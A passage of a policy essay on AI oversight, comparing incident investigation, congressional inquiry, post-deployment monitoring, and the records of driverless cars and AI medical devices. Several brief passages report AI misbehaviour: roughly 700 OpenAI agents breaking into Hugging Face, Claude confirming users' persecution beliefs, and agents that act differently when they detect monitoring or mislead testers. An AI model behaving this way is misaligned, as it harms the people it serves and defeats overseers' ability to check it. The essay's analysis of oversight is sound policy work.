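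A bipartisan bill followed in November. It would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which was published after a series of technology outages. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for AI agents inside the federal government. A combined board would have enough work between major AI incidents to keep good investigators, who might otherwise leave for industry. But ordinary cyberattacks and outages are so common that they could take up most of its time. Congress could prevent this by reserving some of the staff and budget for AI.

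### Congressional inquiries

Congress can also investigate AI incidents. Its committees can subpoena records, question executives under oath and then write a law. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the House Transportation Committee spent 18 months investigating and obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of records. Congress changed the rules for certifying aircraft at the end of 2020, a few months after the committee's final report. But crash investigators had already explained how the plane's software pushed its nose down, so the committee could concentrate on why Boeing and the FAA had allowed that design. Nobody has a permanent duty to do that technical work for AI incidents before Congress investigates.

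Hawley's investigation is more modest so far. As chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, he sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of October 1 and asked for a wide range of documents. The letter does not compel OpenAI to answer, though the possibility of a subpoena gives it a reason to. A Senate subcommittee also has few people who could check the answers against thousands of agent transcripts.

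Committees have many other concerns to cover in a hearing. Hawley's letter linked the breach to warnings that AI could kill everyone. A request to the Speaker of the House, also published by Representative Casar's office, asked for the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath. It raised the threat to millions of jobs as well as the causes of the incidents. Legislators should ask about all of these, but a hearing that does is unlikely to reach the question of why OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7.

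Party control affects which inquiries happen. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that at a House subcommittee hearing on December 2, Democrats signaled plans to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White, 2026) reports that members suggested current law might already provide suitable means of enforcement. An investigation that one party starts may end when the other wins the chamber, and companies can sometimes wait it out.

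Congress is better placed than an investigation board to examine failures of government. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, urges Congress to evaluate systemic failures in a way that leads to meaningful regulation. A committee could ask why no agency had to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Congress could then require such investigations, whereas a board could only recommend this. A committee could also help a future board by ordering developers to preserve their logs and staff messages from the 2026 incidents now, before they are routinely deleted.

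## Watching AI systems in ordinary use

Many harms from AI may never produce an incident to investigate, because the people affected do not complain or do not know that an AI system was involved. Post-deployment monitoring looks for these harms in the records of ordinary use. The NTSB does little of this. Its staff found the pattern of near misses at Washington's airport only after the collision gave them a reason to look. The FDA's Sentinel system, which searches health records for side effects, is a closer model. People who want an "NTSB for AI" that watches models closely are therefore asking for a kind of monitoring that comes mostly from drug safety.

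### Why clean tests are not enough

Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and sees no dangerous behavior. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, the model could still fail up to 300,000 times a day.

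If the true rate is one in ten million, the 10,000 test runs have about a 0.1% chance of including even one failure, but a billion requests a day would produce about 100 failures daily. ChatGPT's users alone sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

Developers can use a small test to estimate the risk of harmful answers across a much larger set of questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test question was to draw out a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refused. They used the ten riskiest questions to estimate how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten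 of the true figure.

That warning is useful before release, but the method has worked only for increases in volume of up to a thousandfold. A test of 10,000 questions would therefore cover ten million requests, or about 14 minutes of use at a billion requests a day. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask.

When failures are rare, automated monitoring can flag far more harmless requests than real failures. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. If 100 of a billion daily requests are failures, it would flag 90 of them, along with about 100,000 harmless requests. A slower second check can remove many of the false alarms, but a rare failure that looks like ordinary conversation will still be very hard to find.

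### Who holds the data

Work on this subject usually starts from *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), which divides monitoring data into three kinds: how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what effects follow. Different organizations often hold each kind, so one may see a harm while another has the evidence of its cause. For example, a bank may notice more customers losing money to scams without knowing whether AI wrote the messages. If it did, the AI's developer has a record of the messages but not of the losses.

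| Source | Who holds it | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage records | Developers, and cloud companies that run models for others | What people ask for and how the model answers | What people do afterward |
| Misuse reports | Developers | New methods of abuse | Abuse that nobody detected, or that took place on another company's model |
| Deployers' complaints | Hospitals, banks, employers and other businesses using AI | Failures at a particular job | Whether the same model is failing elsewhere |
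| User reports | Developers, social media companies and public databases | Problems that people notice and dislike | Harms that people do not recognize |
| Outside signals | Hospitals, banks, police and statistical offices | Actual injuries and losses | Whether AI played any part |

Developers publish some of their usage data, though mostly to show what people do with AI rather than what goes wrong. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives figures by country for a product with more than a billion users, but covers only accounts managed by individuals, not by organizations. The growth figures in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) leave out users under 18, and one set also leaves out banned users. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of adoption, but a safety monitor would particularly want data on both groups.

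Misuse reports are much more detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group whose AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic links the group to Russian espionage. Other companies can use such details to defend themselves. But Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so the report doesn't show how common such attacks are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, in which case no single developer sees all of it.

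Businesses that deploy AI see failures that a developer might not recognize. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says developers should track whether a model's behavior drifts, and hospitals should check whether it fits safely into clinical work. It warns that organizations keep their data separate. A hospital that sees three odd errors may have no way to know that fifty other hospitals have seen them too.

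Users' complaints often arrive sooner. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used software to sort social media posts about AI and found that posts surged after particular product releases and platform events. Some surges were about the privacy and security of AI agents, and others were about the grief of people attached to AI companions. Researchers can use such posts to decide what to investigate, but the people who write them are not a representative sample of users.

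Hospital and fraud statistics count injuries and losses, but they will not show whether AI played a part unless someone asks. Hospitals could ask patients treated for self-harm whether they had used a chatbot, and police could ask fraud victims whether they had heard a cloned voice. Surveys can at least show how many people are exposed. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, more than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

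Stein and colleagues want governments to start by requesting a few simple figures, such as the number of users, use by industry, and how many requests a company declines. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, which could serve as a model. How officials should use the figures is less settled. NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that everyone agreed monitoring was needed but that validated methods were still at an early stage.

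### Reports without a denominator

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. These numbers don't show whether Claude's users were behaving worse than before. The company may have gained users or improved its detection, and some bans are for using Claude from an unsupported country. To calculate a rate, an outsider would need to know how many accounts there were and how thoroughly Anthropic checked them.

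The same problem affects every count of AI incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a rising count can reflect more reporting, more use, or more harm per use. They tried to separate these causes for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimates of the underlying numbers suggest that the technology was not rapidly becoming more dangerous.

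| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | About 60% | About 33% |

The chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation even though the total number of bad responses grew by two-thirds, so a developer and a critic could each fairly cite a different trend. The database has two reports for 2024, when the chatbots gave an estimated 2.4 million bad responses, most of which would not have led to an injury.

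These estimates are rough because they depend heavily on OpenAI's own figures, including its October 2025 finding that about 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that this share applied to other companies' chatbots and throughout both years. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave 59% weight to the conclusion that the rate of harm had fallen as use grew, 10% to the conclusion that it had risen, and 32% to no clear answer. They could not reach a conclusion about cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not reveal themselves and nobody records most of their failed attempts.

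A government could get better denominators for misuse rates by requiring companies to supply them, but it should be careful about which numbers it rewards. Stein and colleagues warn that publishing misuse statistics may give companies a reason to detect less misuse. Requiring companies to report how many conversations they checked, and by what method, would make weaker detection easier to spot.

### Harms that no single incident reveals

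Suppose a model that screens job applications recommends 50% of the men and 48% of equally qualified women. No rejected applicant could detect this gap from her own case. An auditor would need roughly 10,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of finding it with a standard statistical test. Testers could find it before release by changing only the names on identical applications, but only if they thought to check for it. Usage data could help them decide where to look. For instance, if the data show that many employers rely on the same model, those employers may all be repeating its bias.

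Dependence and distorted beliefs are harder to test for because they develop over long conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with this severe potential.

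Testers might miss a failure this common because the worst patterns built up over dozens of exchanges, often with users who kept asking for confirmation. A test that asks one question and grades one answer will not reproduce them. The rule of three does not explain the miss, since a failure this common should turn up about eight times in 10,000 test runs.

Users' ratings would not have exposed the problem either. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Most users who had acted on a distorted belief still expressed that belief rather than regret. A monitoring system that relied on complaints would miss these people, and training models to earn high ratings could make the problem worse.

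For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyze only one conversation at a time, so they could not see someone becoming dependent over several months. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied use over longer periods without publishing anyone's history. It used conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and reported only totals that covered more than 200 users.

Even a long record may not show what caused the harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how antidepressants can appear to cause suicidal thoughts partly because doctors prescribe them to people with severe depression. Similarly, lonely people may seek out AI companions, so finding that heavy users are lonely would not prove that the companions isolated them. Developers could help settle such questions by giving a new feature to randomly chosen users first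 and comparing them with users who don't have it yet.

Averages can also hide the people at most risk. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the example of conversations getting longer, which might be healthy for adults but a sign of emotional dependence in adolescents. Separating the two groups requires knowing users' ages, which makes the monitoring more intrusive.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and many would object to a government agency reading the transcripts. Removing names does not solve this. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) warns that unusual details can still identify a person, so whoever holds the logs also has to limit who can see them and how much is kept.

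Another approach is to let software read the conversations and show people only summaries. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this, which Sharma and colleagues used. A language model first describes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The software groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a summary of each group. A final check looks for any remaining private information before human analysts browse the groups.

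These layers make a leak less likely but do not rule one out, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries. *Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. It does this partly by releasing only keywords that several conversations share. This makes rare failures harder to find, because the method has to hide a problem that appears in only one or two conversations.

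Researchers can avoid depending on developers by asking users for their data. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) studied ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people agreed to share for payment. This method gives outsiders real conversations from competing products, but people who use a chatbot to run scams or are ashamed of relying on one are unlikely to volunteer.

Copying Sentinel's design may be the best compromise for official monitoring. A public body could send every developer the same question, and each would search its own logs and return totals. Officials would rarely need to see a transcript, but they would need a legal right to check a sample, because otherwise each company would be assessing its own product without outside checks.

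### Models that run out of sight

Stein and colleagues note that many people use open-weight models through cloud or app companies, which receive the usage data even when the developer does not. A monitoring law could cover these companies as well as developers.

Monitoring could not do much about a model running on someone's own computer. If criminals move from a monitored service to a private copy, the service's misuse figures will fall even though the crime continues. Officials would then have to rely on outside signals such as fraud losses. Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text or images as AI-generated, might help trace some of the output, but a person who controls the software can often turn them off.

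Studying ordinary use helps with models that can recognize a test, but a capable agent might also identify which ordinary tasks its developer monitors and behave differently during them. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, can give them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They add that researchers have no reliable way to minimize this.

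Records outside the agent's control, like the ones Hugging Face had of the July breach, are a partial answer. A bank's payment records could expose an agent's false report about a transfer. No such record exists when a model gives slightly worse advice because it detects no sign of being checked. To catch that, monitors would have to rerun questions from ordinary use under test conditions and compare the answers.

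## What driverless cars and AI medical devices show

Driverless cars and AI medical devices have been in use for years, so both kinds of oversight have already been tried on AI. Federal oversight of driverless cars is closer to the NTSB model, since no federal agency has to approve a car's automated driving before it carries passengers, and most oversight starts with a crash or a complaint. The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before they are sold.

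### Who oversees a driverless car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for road vehicles, sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. Manufacturers test their own vehicles and certify that they comply. NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. It has no standard for how well an automated system must drive, but it is planning one. According to a rulemaking notice published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA expects to identify driving skills it can assess with objective, repeatable tests.

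Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), gives them five days if a crash killed someone or sent someone to the hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag, or involved a driverless car and led to a vehicle being towed. Companies report most other driverless-car crashes monthly. The order defines a crash as any physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, and companies must report alleged crashes even if they have not verified them. These rules leave much less room for dispute over what to report than the AI laws' term "critical safety incident" does.

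The order has worked as intended for serious crashes. When a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, hit a child near a California school on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). But the order does not require companies to report near misses or miles driven. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the reports are an early warning of defects and were not designed for comparing companies. When some commenters asked for more data, NHTSA replied that this would add to the burden on the 106 companies that must report.

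States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use, and a second agency must approve paid rides. Waymo received its driverless testing permit in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. Arizona required much less. The NTSB can investigate a crash in any state.

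### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB investigated for 20 months and explained in detail how the software had failed. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking for times when the computer was driving.

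The safety operator was watching a television show on her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing causes.

In two of its six recommendations, the board asked NHTSA to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. An investigation board was therefore recommending something close to licensing. NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary. The board also asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, but Uber sold its self-driving unit to another company at the end of 2020. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

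### Cruise's incomplete account

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by the company later found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first crash reports to NHTSA.

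The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide. The later fines were small by comparison: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on the taxi business in December 2024.

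A reporting rule would not have been enough here, because Cruise filed its reports but omitted the most important fact. Officials found out because they could share information with each other and get the full video. The DMV could then act within days because Cruise needed its permit to operate. Frontier AI developers have at least as much control over their evidence as Cruise did, and they have no operating permit that an American agency could suspend.

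### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update. Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that an update widely installed in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

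The first known case was on September 22. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on October 17 because of a news report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus near children getting off. The crash-reporting order had not helped NHTSA find the incident, since the car did not hit anything. The investigators thought other cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

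Waymo began installing a fix on November 5 and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, but it did not decide on a formal recall until December 2. When a company owns all its cars and updates them remotely, it can complete a repair before issuing a recall, which then does little more than document the repair for legal purposes.

The repair did not end the violations. The Austin school district had counted 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026, and sent a remote assistant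 in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The report also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

A software update could not have prevented that mistake on its own, because a person made it. That is a good reason for an outside investigator to examine the whole operation, including the staff. But the investigation is slow. The NTSB published its preliminary facts in March and then added another violation from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

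In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). If so, the problem may be mostly over, though citations depend on somebody seeing the violation.

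### The freeway ban

Waymo's cars also kept driving into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps six times, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall in June, and began returning to freeways on June 25 with new software.

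On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit on November 11. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and will keep the ban until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo said nobody had been hurt in the construction zones, and it stopped using freeways in other states too.

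Waymo then announced two more recalls. One dealt with how its cars respond to police directing traffic, and Waymo had already finished that update. The other dealt with closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that 4,488 vehicles were affected, the whole fleet.

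The California permit worked fairly well here. The DMV acted six days after the Highway 101 incident, without waiting for an injury, and took away only the part of the service that had gone wrong, so Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. Waymo's own committees had also acted quickly in the spring, but they judged the June software good enough, and it lasted a little over four months.

### Waymo's safety record

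The same cars appear to crash much less often than people do. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected from human drivers. Waymo estimates the human figure from crash records for the areas where it operates, adjusted for the roads its cars use and for unreported injuries.

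Waymo did this analysis itself, and the adjustments affect the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately compared crash rates over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% difference, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but only a very large error would erase a difference of two-thirds.

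The low average does not excuse the school-bus violations, because a car can be safer than a human driver over millions of ordinary miles and still have a dangerous fault in a situation it rarely meets. Judging Waymo's cars takes both the average and the recalls, since the average hides the school-bus violations and the recalls alone make the cars seem more dangerous than they are.

Strict approval would have required a company to show with 95% confidence that its cars met Tutt's limit of 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. That would take about 265 million miles without a fatal accident (3 ÷ 1.13 × 100 million, by the rule of three), or about 420 million with one. At two million miles a week, even the shorter distance takes two and a half years. Waymo built up its mileage largely by running a taxi service, so a regulator that insisted on this proof before any public use would have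 prevented the company from collecting it. California's staged permits avoided this problem by letting Waymo collect evidence while its service was still small.

### How AI medical devices reach patients

The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. Most are for radiology, such as software that detects possible brain bleeds and moves those scans to the top of the radiologist's list. More than 95% came through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is similar to one already on sale and usually takes about five months. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but a manufacturer can often rely on tests with stored scans.

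Manufacturers used to have to apply again whenever they made a significant change. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the intended changes, the tests that each new version must pass, and the risks. For example, the maker of the brain-bleed software could use a plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, but not to make it detect tumors. The maker could release the retrained version if it missed no more bleeds than before.

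This is the best existing way to license a product that keeps changing, but it depends on someone having thought of the right tests. A plan for Waymo's software would have caught the September 2025 fault only if it had included a test in which the car might appear to be blocking a stopped school bus.

### Recalls and missing evidence

Four studies of this system from 2025 found limited evidence both before and after clearance. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices. About 56% of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated that none had been done. Only 41 devices had a prospective study, which follows new patients, and 12 had a randomized trial. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave results by sex, so hospitals often couldn't tell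 whether a device worked equally well for women and men.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, mostly for wrong diagnoses or measurements and for software that stopped working or responded late. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Recalled products had often reached the market without clinical validation, which suggests that more testing would have caught some of the faults. The study cannot prove this, because most AI devices had little clinical testing, including those never recalled. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products were more widely used and more people could notice a fault.

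Harm to patients is harder to find in the records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lin, Jain and colleagues, covered 691 devices cleared through 2023. The FDA's database had 489 adverse-event reports about 36 of them, including 30 injuries and one death, and no reports about the other 655. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 943 reports and found that over 98% concerned fewer than five products. They also point out that the reporting form was designed for physical devices and has no good place to record that an algorithm does worse on patients unlike those in its training data.

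Some of the devices with no incident reports are probably safe. But a patient whose cancer the software missed may not learn of it until a year later, and the doctor may blame a difficult scan. Disappointing results can also stay hidden for years. The FDA approved software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and it became standard in American clinics after Medicare began paying for it. A 2015 study compared about 496,000 mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it, and found that radiologists detected cancer no better with the software. No single patient's case could have revealed this, so nobody would have filed an incident report.

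### The two records compared

| | Driverless cars | AI medical devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of entry | No federal approval; nearly five years in California from driverless testing to paid rides across San Francisco | Usually about five months for 510(k) clearance |
| Harms found | Crashes, traffic violations and entry into construction zones | Recalls for wrong results and software failures; few reported injuries |
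| Time to correction | Waymo began its first school-bus and construction fixes 44 and 66 days after the first known events, but both problems came back | About 43% of recalls within a year of clearance; other faults may go unnoticed for much longer |
| Quality of data | Prompt public crash reports, but no near misses or mileage | Few reports, nearly all about a handful of products, and no count of how often anyone uses each device |

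Driverless cars had no federal approval, but they waited longer than FDA-cleared AI medical devices, at least in California, and went into service with more evidence than most of those devices. So the evidence a company must provide to get approval matters more than whether a law requires approval. Supporters of an FDA for AI usually have the drug process in mind, but 510(k) clearance requires much less evidence.

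Failures of driverless cars are better documented after release than those of AI medical devices, largely because they happen in public. Passengers and bystanders film them, school buses carry cameras, and police write tickets. A crash also leaves an injured person or another damaged vehicle. Device makers and hospitals face much less outside pressure to look for errors, which is evident in the FDA's database.

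### How far this carries to general-purpose models

Most chatbot harms are like a missed tumor, because the person who gets bad advice may never find out it was bad, and no police officer sees it happen. Break-ins by AI agents are somewhat more like car crashes, since the victim may notice and have its own records, as Hugging Face did. An investigation board would therefore probably work better for agents than for chatbots.

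When Waymo and its critics compare driverless cars with human drivers, they at least argue over the same measure, crashes per mile. A general-purpose model has no comparable standard unit and no agreed human baseline. Regulators could get closer to such a comparison by assessing one kind of task at a time, for example by counting an agent's unauthorized actions per million coding tasks.

Waymo can also decide where its cars go. After they had trouble with flooded roads in April 2026, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep them off higher-speed roads likely to flood while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA (2026). The developer of a hosted model can do something similar by removing a tool or blocking a website. Keeping a general-purpose model away from a type of question is much harder, because users can ask the same thing in many different ways.

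Human drivers make different mistakes, but every car with the same software can make the same one, as the seven Waymos did on May 18. This danger will be greater with AI models. Each Waymo could have hit only what was in front of it, while copies of a general-purpose model can share a fault and also work together, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

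## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of harm

Waymo could start with a few cars in a few neighborhoods, but the developer of a general-purpose model can release it to millions of people in a day. A government that wants to review the model before release has to judge whether the harm a review might prevent outweighs the benefits people lose while they wait.

### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterward

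Economists have mostly studied this as a choice between safety rules, which apply before an accident, and liability, which makes whoever caused an accident pay for it afterward. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the danger, whether whoever caused the harm could pay for all of it, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

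Liability has two advantages over licensing for frontier AI. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to use that knowledge to prevent it. Liability also costs less to run, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a licensing agency has to review every model, including the safe ones.

The case for rules over liability is stronger when the potential harm is very large. A company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $5 trillion disaster than a $500 billion one. Liability also depends on victims knowing whom to sue, and Hugging Face at first did not know.

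An investigation board would help victims trace a harm to its cause but would do nothing about harms too large for the company to pay for. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using rules and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay for the harm they cause.

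### A simple model

Suppose a government can either let a developer release a new AI model at once and have a board investigate if something goes wrong, or have an agency review the model first. The comparison depends on seven quantities, and the values used here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that the model has a serious flaw | 2% |
| d | Chance that the review catches the flaw | 50% |
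| H | Full harm if nobody ever corrects the flaw | To be calculated |
| c | Share of that harm people suffer before someone corrects the flaw | 100% |
| T | Months of delay | 2 |
| B | Benefit lost per month of delay | $1 billion |
| F | Expected cost of wrongly refusing good models | 0 |

With investigation alone, the expected harm is p·c·H. A review that catches a share d of the flaws reduces the expected harm by p·d·c·H. In exchange, the public loses T·B from the delay and F from mistaken refusals. Approval is therefore better than investigation alone when

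p·d·c·H > T·B + F

In the example, the delay costs $2 billion and the review has a 1% chance of preventing the harm (2% × 50%). The review pays for itself if the harm would be more than $200 billion. That is 200 times the property damage that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The break-even figure changes a great deal with c and d:

| Chance that review catches the flaw (d) | Share of harm suffered before correction (c) | Break-even harm (H) |
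| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | $200 billion |
| 50% | 5% | $4 trillion |
| 5% | 100% | $2 trillion |
| 5% | 5% | $40 trillion |

If the developer can avert 95% of the harm by fixing or withdrawing the model, the case for review becomes 20 times harder to make. People who disagree about licensing may be assuming different values of c. For a flaw in a hosted chatbot that users notice within hours, c could be low. It is close to 100% for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and for harms that spread by themselves, such as a disease. The rows with d at 5% matter because current tests are weak and some models can detect when they are being tested.

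The same formula gives the longest delay worth accepting. If a flaw would cause $1 trillion in harm, a review with a 50% chance of catching it justifies up to ten months of delay when none of the harm can be averted by later correction, but only about 15 days when 95% of it can.

B should include only what the new model adds to existing ones, since those stay on sale during a review. B could still be large. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett's remarks in May, argues that delaying one frontier model could slow progress across the economy. If B were $10 billion a month, the break-even harm in the first row would rise to $2 trillion.

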